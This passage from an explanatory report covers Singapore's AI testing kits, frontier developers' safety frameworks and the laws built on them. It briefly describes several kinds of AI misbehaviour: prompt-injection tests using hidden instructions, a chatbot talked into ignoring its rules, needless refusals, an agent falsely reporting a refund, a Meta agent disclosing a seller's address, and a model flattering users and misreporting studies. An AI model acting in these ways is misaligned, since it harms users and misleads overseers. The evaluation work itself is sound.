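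For less serious failures, a team can compare the application with the staff who now do the work, a competing product, the underlying model or its own previous version. These comparisons are only as demanding as the baseline the team chooses. Suppose the shop's staff misstate the refund policy in 4% of calls. A chatbot with the same error rate would pass, but it might give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about televisions, while the staff's mistakes would probably be more varied.

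Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, passes an application by default if at least 95% of its responses are safe. Litmus offers 1,600 prompts, so an application tested on all of them could pass with 80 unsafe answers. The reasoning for allowing some failures is that most users aren't attackers and no application can resist every attack. Agencies can change the threshold, but even one failure on a high-stakes subject, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

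IMDA advises teams to set thresholds before testing so that they don't adjust them to fit the results. Teams can tighten or relax a threshold afterwards if they document the evidence for doing so. This is useful when the failures turn out to be trivial, but a team with a launch date has an incentive to dismiss serious failures as trivial. A customer could ask to see both the original and final thresholds.

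### What the tests measure

The table summarises the tests for each risk. The examples of failures are invented.

| Risk | Main measure | Test data | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Share of statements that are correct, and share of the necessary facts included | Questions with agreed answers, plus questions outside the application's subject | The shop's chatbot promises a refund after 30 days when the limit is 21 |
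| Bias in decision making | Differences in decisions or errors between groups | Realistic cases with known correct decisions, or copies of a case with one detail changed | A hiring tool rejects a CV after a tester changes the applicant's gender |
| Undesirable content | Share of answers that break the rules | Harmful, borderline and harmless requests | The chatbot insults a customer's religion |
| Data leakage | Share of attempts that reveal sensitive information | Requests for information the application can reach but shouldn't reveal | The chatbot gives one customer another's address |
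| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Share of attacks that succeed | Attack techniques paired with harmful goals | A user talks the chatbot into ignoring its rules |

An evaluator can score a long answer for accuracy by breaking it into separate claims. Suppose a customer asks about returning headphones, and the agreed answer contains five facts. The chatbot makes four claims, three of them correct. Its precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%, and its completeness is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. IMDA suggests that precision might matter more than completeness for a question-answering application, because users can ask follow-up questions if something is missing. But a customer who doesn't know that the shop charges for return shipping has no reason to ask about it.

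When there is no agreed answer, the evaluator can check grounding, meaning whether the source documents support every claim. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the documents are out of date. When the task is to summarise, an application that copies the whole source word for word gets a perfect score for both grounding and completeness, so IMDA suggests measuring length too.

Like NIST's ARIA pilot, the kit also counts needless refusals as failures. One public benchmark, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, for instance because they contain violent words, and 200 prompts that an application should refuse. The shop's chatbot might rightly refuse many of the safe prompts because they have nothing to do with shopping, so the shop would learn more from testing it on ordinary customer requests.

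To test for leaks, a team can plant fake records in the application's data and see whether they turn up in its answers. It can also count failed leaks, such as when the application is asked for someone's address and gives a wrong one. These don't breach anyone's privacy, but the next attempt might. Results can also depend on the language used. When the testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot, it found safeguards that worked in English but failed in Chinese.

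Attacks can come directly from a user or from instructions hidden in something the application reads, such as a web page. To test the second kind, a tester hides instructions in a document, makes an ordinary request that leads the application to open it, and checks whether the application follows them. Measuring how well the application does its normal tasks with and without attacks helps the team tell a security weakness from a general one.

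Public benchmarks give a quick first view of these weaknesses, but the attacks that matter often depend on the application. The British firm Advai tested the application of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages. Advai used prompts from public benchmarks and added 386 written by people, some of them imitating scams. It concluded that finding CheckMate's particular vulnerabilities required tests written for its circumstances.

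### From outputs to components

Output testing checks what the application produces without examining its internal parts. Testers use component testing to find the cause of a failure inside the application. They can examine one part alone, or remove it and see what changes.

In the pilot, Changi General Hospital's tester used this approach to find which step had caused a mistake. IMDA compares an application that searches documents before it answers to a student in an open-book exam, who can turn to the wrong chapter or misunderstand the right one.

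Component testing is also useful when the outputs look fine. The shop's chatbot might retrieve an irrelevant document and still give the correct deadline for returning a television, perhaps because the model saw the policy during training. In that case, it would keep giving the old deadline after the shop changed the policy.

Testers can see how much a component contributes by removing it and repeating the tests. For example, the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, might include an order not to reveal customers' addresses. If the chatbot leaks data in 40 of 200 tests without that order and 38 with it, the order has very little effect. The shop could rewrite it or filter the outputs, but a stricter filter will usually block more legitimate answers too.

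### A parity test for a hiring tool

A parity test compares an application's decisions across groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs through the shortlisting tool, and it selects 60 of the men (30%) and 45 of the women (22.5%). The impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. A ratio below the threshold may indicate bias and is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the tool is unfair.

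The selection rates differ by 7.5 percentage points, but another 400 applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap. An approximate 95% interval shows how much chance could matter:

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The next table compares this result with the result for ten times as many applicants at the same rates.

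| | 200 men, 200 women | 2,000 men, 2,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 60 men, 45 women | 600 men, 450 women |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −1.1 to 16.1 points | 4.8 to 10.2 points |
| 95% interval for the impact ratio | 0.54 to 1.05 | 0.68 to 0.83 |

In the smaller test, the interval for the gap includes zero, so the tool might treat men and women equally. But it might also select women at little more than half the rate for men, so the company can't call the result a pass. The larger test gives good evidence of a real difference, but the impact ratio could still be slightly above 0.8. At these rates, the company would need about 5,300 applicants in each group for the ratio's interval to fall entirely below 0.8.

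A threshold of 0.8 therefore needs a minimum number of applicants and a rule for unclear results. The company could decide in advance to collect more data whenever the interval includes 0.8, and to have someone review the tool's decisions in the meantime. It shouldn't replace the ratio with a test of whether the gap could be zero. With 20,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 30% and 29%, the interval for the gap would exclude zero, even though the impact ratio would be 0.97.

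The impact ratio also doesn't account for which applicants were qualified. AI Verify's toolkit for traditional AI offers ten parity measures, most of which compare the tool's decisions with the correct decisions. An employer that wants to avoid missing good candidates might compare the share of each group's qualified applicants that the tool selects. If nobody reviews the shortlist, the employer might instead compare the share of each group's selected applicants who are qualified. The tool in the earlier example would pass a test of equal error rates despite its impact ratio of 0.69.

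Parity tests based on error rates compare a tool's decisions with labels that are assumed to be correct, but those labels may be unfair. If the company's labels come from managers who underrated women in the past, a tool that copies the managers will look accurate.

A perturbation test avoids this problem by changing one detail of an application and checking whether the decision changes. In the pilot, the firm testing MIND Interview's screening tool similarly gave fictional candidates of different sexes and races identical interview answers, so the quality of the answers couldn't explain differences in their scores. This method can't show how the tool would treat real candidates who express the same ideas differently.

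Removing the word "male" from a CV may not hide the applicant's gender, because indirect clues can remain. In Singapore, for example, a CV that mentions completing National Service suggests the applicant is male. Testers should also read the tool's explanations, because it could recommend a man and a woman equally but give a stereotyped reason for one of them.

### Choosing the test data and how much of it to use

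Good test data resembles the application's real work. A tool that writes up medical consultations, for example, should be tested on realistic notes rather than multiple-choice questions about medicine. The data should include common requests, difficult requests and requests where a mistake would be serious, all worded as real users would type them. IMDA recommends involving subject experts, especially in medicine and law.

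A good metric measures the quality the team cares about and suits the format of the answers. Counting exact matches works for multiple-choice questions but would mark "couch" wrong if the agreed answer was "sofa". Metrics that compare meaning can accept both, but their scores are harder to interpret. The developers of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, measured shared legal wording, checked the meaning of each sentence against the judgment, and had people read the summaries. The finished tool highlights paragraphs with weak support in the source.

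IMDA suggests a rough minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one, with more unusual cases for riskier applications. Small samples can miss fairly common failures. An application that passes all 50 prompts could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 6%. With 200 prompts, that figure falls to about 1.5%. For very rare failures, IMDA repeats the pilot report's estimate of 10,000 prompts, which the earlier calculation showed is too low for the stated confidence level.

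Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so IMDA also recommends repeating tests. A team should look at the average, best and worst results. For example, if the shop's chatbot has error rates of 1.2%, 1.5% and 2.4% in three runs, its average of 1.7% is within the shop's 2% limit but its worst run isn't. A team that can't repeat the whole test can rerun a smaller set, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers.

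Repeating a test doesn't replace adding new questions. Running 600 questions five times produces 3,000 answers, but if none of the questions is about faulty televisions, testers still won't learn how the application handles that topic.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Testers can have these answers scored by people, fixed rules or a language model. People are the most reliable at difficult judgements but can't read everything. Fixed rules cost little to run, are consistent, and work well for checks such as whether an answer contains a credit card number, but they miss unusual wording. A language model can assess open-ended answers at scale, but it may be inconsistent, give longer answers higher scores or share the weaknesses of the application it is judging. Training a model specially for the task can make it more consistent, but it may then be of little use for other tasks.

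Suppose an AI evaluator catches 90% of the shop chatbot's bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It marks 9% of all answers as bad. The true failure rate is lower:

(measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (9% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) ≈ 4.7%

For example, out of 1,000 answers, about 47 are bad, and the evaluator catches 42 of them. It also flags 48 of the 953 good answers, so it flags 90 in total, or 9%. More than half of the flagged answers are good. If the shop's threshold were 5%, the chatbot would fail on the raw score and narrowly pass after the correction.

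The correction depends on knowing how often the evaluator is wrong. Suppose the shop's staff checked 200 good answers and found that the evaluator had flagged 10 of them, or 5%. With a sample that small, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The chatbot's true failure rate could then be from almost zero to about 7%, which makes the narrow pass unconvincing.

IMDA recommends having human experts check a sample of an AI evaluator's decisions, but the kit doesn't include this correction. The shop could go further and have staff read all 90 flagged answers, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many bad answers the evaluator missed. This would take much less time than reading all 1,000 answers.

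### Assessing the results and retesting

Meeting the threshold isn't enough if the remaining failures are dangerous. In IMDA's example, an application with 99% accuracy passes, but the other 1% could include critical mistakes, so the team should read the failures and break down the scores by subject, language or group. It should also check the test itself, since a very low score may come from a faulty evaluator.

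After launch, the team should retest on a schedule, when users report a new kind of problem, and after significant changes such as switching to another model. A small selection of the original tests is enough for a routine check. After a significant change, the team should rerun the same benchmarks, because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, a new instruction that stops the chatbot revealing addresses might also stop it confirming a customer's own delivery address.

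### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark is valid if its score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Many AI benchmarks give little evidence of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Roughly half were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but lacked a clear, agreed definition of them.

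A benchmark can also measure a skill it wasn't meant to test. If a logic puzzle requires the answer in a complicated format, a model may solve the puzzle and still be marked wrong. The score then reflects both reasoning and formatting, so a buyer can't tell which one the model is bad at.

The Starter Kit deals with some of these problems by telling teams to define undesirable content for their own application, use realistic requests and calculate intervals across repeated runs. It is weaker on showing that a score predicts how the application will perform after launch. The shop could check this by comparing its test results with the 200 real conversations its staff mark each month. If the chatbot got 1.5% of the test questions wrong but makes mistakes in 6% of real conversations, the test questions were probably too easy or too different from what customers ask.

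IMDA chose AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, as a core benchmark, meaning one it recommends for a common situation. The public part of version 1.0 has 1,200 prompts, 100 for each of 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Testers can request the full set of 24,000 prompts from MLCommons. Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's free testing software, includes nine of the 12 kinds of harm and leaves out privacy, intellectual property and defamation.

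AILuminate gives every application the same prompts, so its results are easier to compare than those from tests that companies write for themselves. A fair comparison also requires the same evaluator. Moonshot pairs the benchmark with the model LlamaGuard, which missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives, but users can choose a different evaluator. In the earlier example, an imperfect evaluator produced a measured failure rate of 9% when the true rate was 4.7%, so two companies using different evaluators could get very different scores for equally safe applications. A developer could also tune an application to handle the public prompts without making it safer in general.

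IMDA recommends AILuminate for harms in a "Western context", but the benchmark doesn't cover Singapore's slang, languages or laws. In January 2026, IMDA was still developing benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia. In the meantime, it suggested alternatives such as SGHateCheck, which tests for hateful content in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, a local form of English. In a 2024 exercise, IMDA and partners from nine Asian countries also found that cultural bias in language models was not uncommon in everyday use, and that gender bias was the most frequent kind.

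None of these benchmarks would test whether the shop's chatbot knows the refund policy. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes standard benchmarks as a reasonable starting point but often insufficient for a particular application. But the more closely a test fits one application, the harder it is to compare the result with anyone else's. The institute wants shared rules for reporting results, which would at least let a buyer see what each company tested and how.

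### What the kit for agents adds

On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a second kit, for testing AI agents. More than 20 companies that use or test agents contributed, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their experience is valuable, but those that sell agents also have an interest in keeping the tests manageable. According to AsiaOne, the kit has four steps: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest.

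The main addition is that testers examine the steps an agent takes to reach its result. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can issue refunds. The checks below follow the list reported by Chee, but the examples are invented.

| What the tester checks | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | Did it use the refund system correctly? |
| Information | Did it open only this customer's order? |
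| Decisions | Did it check the purchase date before approving the refund? |
| Actions | Did it issue one refund, for the right amount? |
| Permissions | Did it send refunds above $100 to staff, as its rules require? |
| Safeguards | If it tried to exceed the limit, did the system stop it? |

If the agent reaches the right result in 97 of 100 test cases, it scores 97% on an output test. But if testers find in the logs that it opened other customers' orders in 12 of those 97 cases, it handled only 85 correctly from start to finish. Each of the other 12 might be a privacy breach that no customer would notice.

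In Canada, a Meta AI agent handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A test that checked only whether the agent had arranged a sale could have counted this as a success.

When an agent has to follow a fixed procedure, Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence of its actions. When the agent can choose its own route, a tester should check important milestones and the final state, such as whether the payment system shows the correct refund. The tester should also compare what the agent did with what it reported, because it might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

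The test environment needs realistic tools, permissions and memory, but the team must isolate it so that a test can't send anyone real money. Testers should also check what happens when a tool stops working or returns nonsense. If the refund system times out, for example, a badly designed agent might try again and pay the customer twice.

The second kit builds on Singapore's governance framework for agents. In that framework, IMDA advises organisations to consider what actions an agent can take, how independently it acts, and whether anyone can reverse what it does. The shop can delete a draft email but may struggle to recover a mistaken refund. Limiting the agent's access to tools reduces the possible damage and leaves less to test.

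Singapore AISI acknowledges that reading the logs reliably at scale, with limited resources, is still hard. An AI evaluator could help, but small error rates add up over many steps. If it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable steps and each task has 20 steps, it will flag at least one step in about 64% of the tasks the agent did correctly, assuming the errors are independent. If the shop makes it less strict to reduce false alarms, the evaluator may miss a step where the agent opened the wrong customer's file.

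Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has also called for tests of agents' intermediate steps. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, she added that users will eventually need standards to assure them that a system is good enough, but said this work was in its "very early days". Until such standards exist, the shop has to set its own limit on wrongly opened files.

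## AI developers' frontier safety frameworks and the laws built on them

Companies that build the most capable AI models have published frontier safety frameworks, which start from a short list of catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The shop in the earlier examples instead chooses which risks to test its refund agent for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve of these frameworks from 2025, including ones from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA.

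In a frontier safety framework, a developer names severe risks, sets capability thresholds, describes how it will test for them, and sets out which results would lead to safeguards or a halt. A capability threshold is an ability a model would need before the risk became serious, whereas the shop's 2% error limit concerns how often the chatbot fails in use. A model can cross a capability threshold even if it refuses every dangerous request, because someone might bypass its refusals or steal it. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

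### Three companies' frameworks compared

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its DeepMind laboratory uses.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
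| Thresholds | Four, each described in words | "High" and "Critical" for each risk | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
| Tests | No fixed list; a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | Automated tests, then closer study by experts where needed | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment |
| Response | Planned safeguards for each threshold; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

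The frameworks list different risks. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and reports the results, but its policy has no threshold for those skills. OpenAI's 2025 framework has one, and on 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. The framework calls for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public, which the framework allows if the company judges the safeguards sufficient.

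Anthropic's promises to delay are narrower. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biology threshold wouldn't trigger them. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

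### A biology decision, worked through

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon of this kind.

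Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the biology tests in detail. Three automated tests concerned CB-1, and two concerned CB-2. Anthropic had set a threshold for each test, above which it would consider the result notable.

| Automated test | Threshold | Mark | Result |
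|---|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks about obtaining a virus | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average score, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | CB-1 | Success on all 10 target viruses with at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences behave, and designing new ones | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Passed |
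| Predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

The RNA test's second, harder threshold was an average score above the best human's. One attempt by Mythos 5.1 beat the best human at prediction. The data for both CB-2 tests were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

Mythos 5.1 passed both automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached CB-2. Anthropic treats these tests as early indicators, because someone developing a weapon also has to choose a good approach, notice mistakes and make the result work outside a computer. To assess those abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on people's experience of working with the model.

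Experts in biology and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated how much it had added on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant that it provided rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0.

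The reviewers also found that the model rarely had new ideas, agreed too readily with whatever the user proposed, and sometimes misreported the findings of published studies. Some of its figures were guesses. It usually corrected a bad plan when challenged, but only a user with the right expertise would know to challenge it. This was Anthropic's main reason for deciding the model couldn't replace the expert.

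One exercise gives some reason for doubt. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had the plant disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered said the task would have been impossible without the model.

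The exercise suggests that the model can replace some expertise, though plant disease specialists aren't necessarily world-leading, and five teams is a very small sample. The human tests also generally used an early helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects this version's weaknesses were more pronounced than the finished model's, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

Anthropic partly made up for the uncertainty with safeguards. The public version of the model, Fable 5.1, blocks many requests about biology, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which blocks fewer. These restrictions go further than those on Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic plans to respond to CB-2 mainly by extending its existing protections to more uses, so a CB-2 finding might have changed the safeguards less than the wording of the threshold suggests. Governments would still have learned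 from such a finding that a model could now substitute for a scarce weapons expert.

Safeguards like these also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks on an earlier model, Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic can make a change like this without revising any threshold, so an outsider can't tell from the threshold alone how much protection a model has.

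### The next two models

Anthropic reached the same decision twice more that autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1.

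Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which teams wrote research reports with the model's help, including one set about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how original its ideas were.

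Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Anthropic could answer that no single number should, but a reader still can't tell whether 30 working days, or a feasibility score of 6, would have changed the decision. Unless Anthropic says what results would change its decision, each new model can be a little better than the last and still seem too similar to justify a different one. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

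OpenAI makes similar judgements about biology. It found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life sciences research, met its High threshold for biology and chemistry but not its Critical one. High roughly corresponds to CB-1 because it concerns helping novices make known weapons. Critical includes helping experts create new ones.

### From company policies to law

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024.

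Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to include thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

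The EU and three US states have since turned parts of this arrangement into rules.

| | Write and publish | Report | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A framework, and a report on each model, for the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A public framework, and a public report with each new model | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | None required, but developers must disclose the role of any outside evaluators |
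| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A public framework | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Duties broadly similar to the other two states' | Duties broadly similar to the other two states' | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, separate from its rules on high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply, as following a harmonised standard would. Signing the Code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign, and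 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Code also requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define their own levels of risk for each, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

This may already have affected what Anthropic measures. Its own policy has no threshold for manipulation, but the Mythos 5.1 system card compares a test result with one. That threshold presumably comes from Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which covers the EU Code and SB 53. A version of the model without safety training scored in the "Tier 2" range on a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

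California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that tested only for disasters that large could therefore miss some that SB 53 covers.

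The Californian law requires a developer to follow its own published framework, but doesn't set a maximum level of risk. The developer must publish any significant change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million. The state can now take a company to court for ignoring a threshold it published, which wasn't possible when the framework was voluntary.

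New York's law works similarly. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and that fines for a first violation reach $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says Illinois's law is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

Some developers now keep one document for legal compliance and another for their wider safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Separating the documents keeps the legal one clear, but it probably means a state can enforce only part of what the company has promised.

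The G7 countries took a lighter approach with the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Developers voluntarily answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but it sets no thresholds and requires no audit. Microsoft helped to revise the framework in 2026.

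### Thresholds that developers can revise

Because most of these rules hold a developer to its own framework, a developer may be able to avoid breaking them by changing the framework first. The companies have changed their frameworks often:

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold |
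| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its ASL-3 security measures to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Stopped promising to keep risk acceptably low whatever its competitors do |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added Tracked Capability Levels and a stricter security standard |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
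| July 2026 | Anthropic | Ruled out one way of crossing its threshold for automated AI research |

The revisions don't all loosen the rules. Anthropic's trust, whose members oversee the company's mission, gained real powers in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls Google's changes an overall improvement but says the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgement. OpenAI's 2025 version gave more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objects that this version doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

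OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework drew wider criticism, including coverage in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The earlier version set the Critical threshold for persuasion at a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but thought OpenAI should still track it. The EU Code has since included manipulation in its list of risks for developers that sign it.

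Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026. Under the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant threshold or had the required safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

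That could happen, but Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't yet. The argument would also justify almost any relaxation by a company with competitors, and Anthropic benefits commercially from being free to continue. In its favour, Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite openly, and the new policy requires its board and trust to explicitly approve any decision to proceed in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

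The July change concerned a threshold that some observers believe Anthropic is close to. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of progress in one. If the usual rate is a ninefold improvement a year, that would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in one year.

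Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its usual speed. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not be crossed under the July wording because the overall pace hadn't increased. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect this.

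According to Mowshowitz, METR had estimated by November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. He rejected the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 remained below the threshold. Faster research doesn't necessarily mean equally fast progress, so METR's estimate doesn't prove him right. But outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic holds most of the evidence and had revised the definition four months earlier.

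METR's tests of Opus 5.5 couldn't establish whether Anthropic had followed its policy. METR (2026) wasn't asked to check this and had access to the model for ten business days. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

The developers' best reply is that nobody yet knows how to write a good fixed limit, and the biology tests support this. A law banning any model that beat experts' average score on the virology questions would have banned Mythos 5.1, which scored more than twice that average. Yet experts who worked with the model found serious mistakes that the questions hadn't revealed. Anthropic also plans to drop the DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. NIST's evaluation guidance sets no fixed limits either.

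This is a good reason to let developers change their tests as they learn more, but not to let the company that profits from a release also decide what the results mean. A law could let developers choose their tests and still require them to state beforehand what evidence would change their decisions, much as IMDA advises companies to set thresholds before testing. It could also require an outside body to approve any loosening. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

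Illinois's audits could be a step towards this, depending on what auditors have to judge. Anthropic already commissions a review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same brief could confirm that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 and published the results, but couldn't say whether the model belonged below CB-2.

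## Whether frameworks change how AI is built and used

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without learning whether the framework made its AI safer or fairer. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar systems built with and without the framework. Most research has been on easier questions, such as whether anyone has tested the tools, whether employers obey an audit law, and how a few projects turned out.

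### Few tools come with evidence that they work

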